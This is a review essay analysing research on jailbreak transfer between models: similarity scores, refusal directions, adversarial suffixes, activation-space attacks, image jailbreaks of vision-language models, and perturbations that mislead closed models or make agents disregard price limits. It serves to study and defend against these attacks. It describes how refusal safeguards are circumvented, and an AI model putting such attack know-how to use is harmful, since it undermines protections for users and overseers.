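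To measure internal similarity, the team gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations about four fifths of the way through its layers. For each pair of models, they then compared the two lists of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, dividing the number of neighbours the lists shared by the number of distinct prompts in the two lists combined. A score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of 100 neighbours on average, while unrelated lists would share about one. The prompts were harmless so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse.

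They measured transfer by how well an input's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen input that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the first model predicts success on the second no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the values for the two directions.

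No pair of models with high internal similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer followed similarity more closely. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share. Their paper has also had the title *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which is a stronger claim than saying that similarity predicts transfer.

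### What the correlation measures

AUROC can be high even when the transfer rate is low. Suppose 2,000 inputs succeed on model A but only 50 succeed on model B, and those 50 are the strongest on A. The AUROC is then 1, although only 2.5% of A's successful jailbreaks work on B. AUROC is therefore a better measure of similarity than a transfer rate, since it doesn't fall just because B is hard to jailbreak. But if some of the 33 methods work on almost every model and others on almost none, a jailbreak's strength on one model will help predict its success on any other, even a dissimilar one. This could explain the dissimilar pairs with strong transfer.

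Most of the inputs were also not built using any of the 20 models. The experiment therefore tests whether two models fail on the same items in a fixed list, while most transfer experiments test whether an attack fitted to one model works on another. Capability could account for some shared failures. For example, a model can only give a harmful answer to an encoded request if it can decode the request. Two large models might both be able to do so, and might also represent harmless prompts similarly because both understand them well.

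A bigger problem is that 57 of the 190 pairs formed by the twenty models are within a family. Related models are likely to have similar activations, and their developers probably gave them similar safety training, so they would tend to fail on the same inputs even if internal similarity had no effect. Angell and colleagues note that developers often train a family's smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, or on the same data. Similarity scores above 0.5 were also rare. If most of them come from related models, the finding that similar models never have weak transfer is mainly a finding about families. Plotting only the 133 pairs from different families would help settle this.

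The closer relation among large models is based on very little data. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The six models form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. The team also compared models at the layer that best predicted transfer. That is reasonable for building a predictor, but it makes the relation look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

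The standard for success on the target is also lenient, because only one of the ten answers has to be harmful and the answers varied widely. For nearly one in five inputs, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also tried to change the similarity between models, because a correlation across existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers increased both their internal similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks from the imitator to the model it imitated.

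They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Part of the increase may be specific to the test, because the imitators' training prompts included the 10,000 used to measure similarity.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but imitation changes a model's outputs as well as its activations. By learning to give similar answers, the imitator may come to compute a similar function, which is enough for attacks on the input to transfer. The experiment doesn't show whether transfer rose because the activations became more alike or because the answers did. Similarity also rose early in training and then levelled off, and the rise in transfer didn't closely follow it. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer,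 while a jailbreak depends on the whole model. That's plausible, but it would also mean the score misses much of what matters for transfer.

The way they selected inputs could also affect the result. At several points during training, they measured how well inputs that were strong on the imitator worked on the imitated model. If training made the imitator harder to jailbreak, fewer inputs would still count as strong, and those might be the ones that work on almost any model. Transfer would then appear to rise even if the two models had not become more alike. Testing the same inputs on a third, unrelated model would reveal this. Another test would be to train the imitator on the third model's answers. If transfer depends on similarity to a particular model, transfer to the original target should then rise less.

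When Angell and colleagues trained a model to imitate another from its own family, the similarity between the two hardly changed. They take this as a sign that there is a limit to how similar imitation can make two models. Alternatively, related models may have already gained most of their similarity from shared data or earlier imitation. Imitation also doesn't guarantee transfer, as Meade and colleagues' imitator of Llama 2 showed.

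Angell and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in the models' representations, not merely because safety training fails to cover unusual inputs. Their results don't rule out the simpler explanation, because if two models represent ordinary language similarly, safety training may generalise similarly in both and leave the same gaps.

### The refusal direction

The similarity score covers everything the models represent at one layer. Ball and colleagues instead studied one direction that is closely connected with refusal. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the activations at the last token of a request reflect what the model has computed from all of it. The refusal direction at a given layer is

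v = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests).

Earlier work found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it reduces refusals of harmful ones. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it. Ball and colleagues used the layer where the direction had the strongest effect.

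They measured three quantities for every combination of request and suffix:

- **Starting alignment:** the dot product of v and the activations for the request alone, a·v.
- **Push:** how far the suffix lowers that value, a·v − a′·v, where a′ is the activations for the request with the suffix.
- **Sideways shift:** how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to v.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and v is (1, 0). If a suffix moves the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the starting alignment is 3, the push is 2 and the sideways shift is 1.

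The models were Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The team tested each of a model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A person checked 2,000 of the answers and agreed with the automatic judge on 98.65% of them.

A logistic regression then estimated how each quantity changes the odds that a suffix works, accounting for differences in how easy requests are to jailbreak and how strong suffixes are in general. The coefficients below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in each quantity. A positive coefficient means higher odds of success, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

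| Suffixes built on → tested on | Starting alignment | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → itself | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna → itself | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 → itself | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 → itself | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3.2 | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* |

Within a single model, the push away from refusal was the best predictor of success, except in Vicuna, where the request's starting alignment mattered more. With the other quantities held at their averages, one extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2, 21 on Qwen and 37 on Llama 2. Vicuna is the least safety-trained of the four and answers some harmful requests without any suffix, which may be why the request matters more there. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly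 predicted whether a suffix built for one would work on the other.

A successful suffix predictably reduces activity along a direction known to control refusal, just as any attack that turns "dog" into "cat" in an image classifier must raise the cat score relative to the dog score. The result is still somewhat informative, because the suffixes could have worked another way, such as by making the model misunderstand the request while leaving v unchanged. The sideways shift would include such effects, and it mattered less in every model.

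### One pair of models, two directions

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, using 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen showed much the same pattern as Qwen's own suffixes. In the other direction, none of the three quantities had a significant effect. Very few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, so the regression had few successes to fit, and the lack of a significant effect is not evidence against the pattern.

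The team describes the results as pointing to broadly shared mechanisms. But the same regression result in several models doesn't show that one suffix has the same effect in all of them. A suffix could push Llama 3.2 strongly away from refusal and leave Qwen unaffected, even if suffixes with a stronger push work more often in both models. A more direct test would measure each suffix's push in both models and correlate the two. If the correlation were high even for suffixes that fail on the second model, the two models would be responding to the same thing in the text, whatever their levels of safety training.

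### Does every model having a refusal direction mean that models share a feature?

A refusal direction is weak evidence of a shared feature, because the definition produces one for any model, since average activations on two different sets of requests will always differ somewhat. The direction's control over refusal is better evidence, but developers trained all these models to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Suppose someone trained two models to answer in French whenever a question mentions a colour. Each would probably have a direction that separates questions with colours from those without, and adding it might well make the model answer in French. This would show that both models had learned the task, but not that they had learned it in the same way.

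The refusal directions of two separately trained models can't be compared number by number. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call external tools, points out that even models from the same family have different activation coordinates. It therefore fits a map from one model's activations to the other's on harmless inputs before transferring a direction between them.

This problem is much smaller for a pretrained model and the chat models made from it, because they start from the same weights. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public set of example answers; and the official chat model. They took the refusal direction from one version, added it to another's activations, and counted how often that version then refused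 harmless requests. Without the added direction, the models refused at most 1% of these requests.

| Direction taken from | Base model | Tulu version | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Tulu version | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Official chat model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two and almost no effect on the official chat model. Du and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage changes the refusal direction, and report the same for a Qwen and a Gemma model. The 85% for the Tulu version is an exception, although the base direction didn't reduce that version's refusals of harmful requests.

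By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three versions. A classifier built on the base model's activations identified true statements in the other versions about as accurately as classifiers built on those versions' own activations. The truth direction therefore seems to form while a model learns to predict text, while the refusal direction seems to form mostly later. This favours the view that models have refusal directions because developers train them to refuse.

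But the Tulu version's direction worked almost as well on the official chat model as the chat model's own direction. The two versions were fine-tuned differently, so the definition alone wouldn't produce this much similarity. They also share pretrained weights, which could have led both to the same direction, so the result doesn't show that models trained from scratch would converge.

Refusal isn't purely a product of safety training either. Kissane and colleagues argued in 2024 that base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Du and colleagues credit them with showing that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. However, recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their training text. A reply to the 2024 post, *base llms refuse too*, reports that Pythia 12B, an older model, also refused 13% of harmful requests. Its training text,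 the Pile, predates ChatGPT. Some of what models share may therefore come from people's refusals in ordinary text, and so from shared data statistics.

Work on different languages within one model also links the refusal direction to learned refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that a direction computed from English requests affected refusal in all four languages tested. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model's safety training had largely failed, had no measurable effect in any language, including their own. Weak knowledge of those two languages could also have made these directions noisy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

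A model may have more than one refusal feature to compare. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different sets of requests. Every direction made the models refuse, but in different styles, and some produced refusals that cite the model's own limitations. Two models' directions could therefore look different because researchers used different requests, or look alike because both are averages over several kinds of refusal.

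Few studies directly compare refusal directions across model families. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports that the refusal directions of a Qwen and a Ministral model relate to a fixed list of 20 concepts in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.865. The paper is a single-author preprint, and similar refusal training could produce the same result. A stronger test would compare models trained to refuse different things. If their refusal directions still related to concepts such as deception or danger in the same way, similar refusal training could not fully explain the similarity.

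## Attacks that enter through internal representations

In 2024, two research groups found that images that jailbreak one vision-language model almost never work on others. This was unexpected, because adversarial images transfer between classifiers and jailbreak suffixes sometimes transfer between language models.

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder such as CLIP turns a picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model reads them together with the user's text. An image jailbreak is a picture that makes the system answer harmful requests, and unlike an ordinary adversarial example, it doesn't have to resemble a photograph.

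### More than 40 vision-language models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models with different encoders, language models and training data. They built images to jailbreak 30 of these models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke its source model on a wide range of requests but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Images built to jailbreak eight models at once worked on all eight but on no models outside the group.

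The targets' resistance to attack doesn't explain these failures, though it might when suffixes fail on closed models. Some of the language models had no safety training, and direct attacks succeeded about equally fast on every model the team tried them on.

The exceptions were very close relatives of the source. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. One image brought its source model's score to about 87.5%. On three models that started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The effect faded as a source model continued to train. An image built after one pass through the data raised the score after three passes from about 30% to about 40%. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score close to the maximum.

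This failed for only one of the close relatives, whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. In the other models, both were trained together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how visual information enters the language model.

They also suggest that images give the search too much freedom. They estimate that there are at most about 10^100 possible suffixes of the usual length but around 10^2,000,000 possible images, so the search can easily find an image that suits one particular model, or eight. But attacks on image classifiers still transfer, even though a photograph can also be altered in an enormous number of ways, so the number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation.

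In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested a different design, Chameleon, which has no projector. It converts images into tokens, like words, and learns from both together. The table shows the share of 80 harmful requests that two other models answered when the team used attacks built on Chameleon-7B.

| Target | No attack | Image jailbreaks | Text suffixes |
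|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-30B | 0% | 0% | 3–6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 9% | 10% | 8–41% |

The difference between 9% and 10% is one request. The text suffixes did better, though their results varied widely with the number of requests used to build them.

Some of the image results are uninformative, however. To build the images, the team replaced Chameleon's conversion of images into tokens with an approximation. In a test with a separate image for each request, one kind of image worked on 70% of requests with the approximation but on none with the normal Chameleon-7B, so it could hardly be expected to work on another model. The other kind still worked on 48% of requests with the normal model, so its failure to transfer is more informative.

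### Adding the same numbers to two networks

The rotation argument of Gupta and colleagues predicts that a perturbation added to the activations won't transfer unless the two networks' internal coordinates are aligned. They tested this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers, all about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, that differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and added it either to the pixels or to the activations of a hidden layer. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on their source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on their source networks but mostly failed on the others. Making them larger, or building them on up to seven networks at once, didn't help.

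The test may have been easy for the pixel perturbations, because their size limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would be about four times the usual 16/255, which is enough to draw a visible object of the target class. Any accurate classifier might recognise such an object, regardless of its hidden flaws.

The failure of the activation attacks doesn't show that the ten networks had different features, because these attacks would fail even if universality were true in its strongest form. Suppose two networks contain the same detectors, but the curve detector is neuron 12 in one and neuron 40 in the other. An attack that raises neuron 12 adds a curve in the first network and something else in the second. Reordering neurons is a simple case of the rotations and reflections in the theory, and training can easily produce it.

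Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks' activations differ less at that stage. Another possible reason is that early convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, so a shape drawn across the activations appears in the same place in every network, even if the neurons that carry it have different roles.

Attackers can also target internal features through the input. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) used a hidden layer of one classifier to guide changes to an image, and reported targeted attack results more than 30% better than those of competition-winning methods. The paper infers that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. But the attack changes only pixels, so it could also transfer between networks that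 compute similar functions with different internal representations.

### When activation attacks do transfer

Successful transfer of these attacks is more informative than failure. If adding the same vector to two networks' activations has the same effect on both, the attacked direction must play a similar role in each network's coordinates, which an input attack can't show.

Gupta and colleagues tested eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, divided into three groups so that models in the same group had the same number of activations per layer. They replaced the jailbreak suffix with learned vectors that don't correspond to any words and fed these directly into the model. The vectors rarely affected other models in the same group, but they were also unreliable on the models they were trained on, which weakens the result.

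The team then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave 13 related models in all. Attacks transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. To compare the models internally, the team ran 100 ordinary text passages through them and measured the similarity of their activations with cosine similarity, which depends on the coordinates, and CKA, which rotation does not affect.

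| | Fine-tuned versions of one model | Separately developed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| CKA | above 0.99 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of activation attacks | consistent, often complete | rare |

Attacks didn't transfer between some separately developed models that had a CKA near 0.99 and a cosine near zero. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models' geometry matched almost perfectly apart from a rotation, which would make this an example of an attack failing between models with much in common. However, the paper's CKA formula omits the usual step of subtracting each neuron's average activation. If those averages are large, they alone can push the score towards 1, so the high values may be weak evidence about the rest of the geometry.

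The successful attacks are good evidence that the 13 models have matching geometry, but the models inherited it from the same weights. To test universality, researchers would need separately trained models. They could find the rotation that best aligns two models on ordinary inputs, apply it to an attack built on the first, and try the result on the second. If the attack then worked, the two models would share geometry they had not inherited. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning representations restores transfer for both language models and vision-language models. This result is stronger evidence for universality if the aligned models had separate origins.

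### Is an image an input or an activation?

Gupta and colleagues propose that the image jailbreaks failed to transfer because an image acts on a language model much like a perturbation of its activations. Every model receives text as the same words, but each model's projector turns an image into a kind of vector specific to that model.

They first checked that text attacks transfer between vision-language models, using 16 models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used. They built each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14. Success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when source and target had the same language model. The models received no images, so the vision encoder unsurprisingly made little difference. The experiment mostly tests the language models, and shared weights could explain much of the pattern.

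Gupta and colleagues then compared how the models represent 100 ordinary images. Just after the projector, no two models had similar activations. In the last layer, activations were very similar between models built on the same language model. They next skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks did transfer. They conclude that the projectors keep image jailbreaks from transferring, while the language models behind them are similar enough to share attacks.

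This account of where the models differ is plausible, but a rotation can't fully explain the failed transfers. An image jailbreak enters as pixels, so it would transfer between any two models that computed the same function, whatever their internal coordinates. The failed transfers therefore show that the models respond differently to these images, which a failed activation attack could not show. The models may still respond similarly to photographs, which look nothing like the images an unrestricted search can produce.

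An image jailbreak may fail to transfer because it exploits quirks of its source model, much as some attacks on classifiers exploit irregularities that only one network has. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures to such overfitting and report image jailbreaks that transfer from a single source model to other open and commercial models. If they are right, differently aligned projectors don't completely prevent transfer, and the failures in 2024 came partly from how researchers searched for the images.

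### Altered images that fool closed models

Other researchers have altered photographs to make closed vision-language models misdescribe them, rather than answer a harmful request. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, built perturbations on three CLIP encoders, with an average limit of 8/255 per pixel. Another model judged whether the captions were wrong. The attack succeeded on 80% of images with GPT-4o, 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% with GPT-5.4. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also reports success against GPT-4o, using universal perturbations built on a public CLIP model.

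These attacks have an easier goal than the image jailbreaks. To cause a wrong caption, an attack only has to remove or change some of the information about the picture in the encoder's output, whereas a universal image jailbreak has to make the language model comply with many different requests. Gupta and colleagues point to this difference and add that some successful attacks used recognisable content or aimed at a particular output. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

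The closed models might also contain CLIP or a close relative of it. Their developers don't say which encoders they use, but tests on open models can show how much a shared encoder helps an attack transfer. When Zhang and colleagues built their attack on a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded on 55% of images with LLaVA, which uses that encoder, and on 39% and 41% with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which use others. An older attack in the same test succeeded on 46%, 31% and 32%. Sharing the encoder added about 15 percentage points for both attacks, but most of the effect remained without it. Testing random noise of equal size would show how much of that remaining effect comes from the models' sensitivity to any perturbation.

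*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which uses altered images to make AI agents disregard price limits, found a larger gap in a preliminary test. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a standard CLIP encoder, 52% on the CLIP variant EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper concludes that the attack partly exploits geometry specific to CLIP. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time when built on one open model and 41% when built on two, but adding more models raised the rate only to 45%. The first two models evidently shared most of the weaknesses that this method could find in GPT-4o.

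A shared encoder therefore helps misdescription attacks transfer but isn't necessary. For jailbreaks, it isn't sufficient, since Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even between models with the same encoder. Deriving encoders from a common model may not be enough for misdescription attacks to transfer either. *VEAttack* (2025) built perturbations on the encoder of Qwen-VL, which is based on a large CLIP model, and found that they hardly worked on other vision-language models. The paper attributes this to a shift in the encoder's features. That would fit Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks lost their effect as the source model continued to train.

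Attacks that make models misdescribe an image may also transfer between models that rely on different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the 20% that mattered most to the CLIP encoder inside it. The patches on both lists made up 11% of those on either list, which is what two random selections would give. SigLIP and two CLIP encoders overlapped by 10% to 16%. This evidence depends on attention maps, which may be a poor guide to what a model uses.
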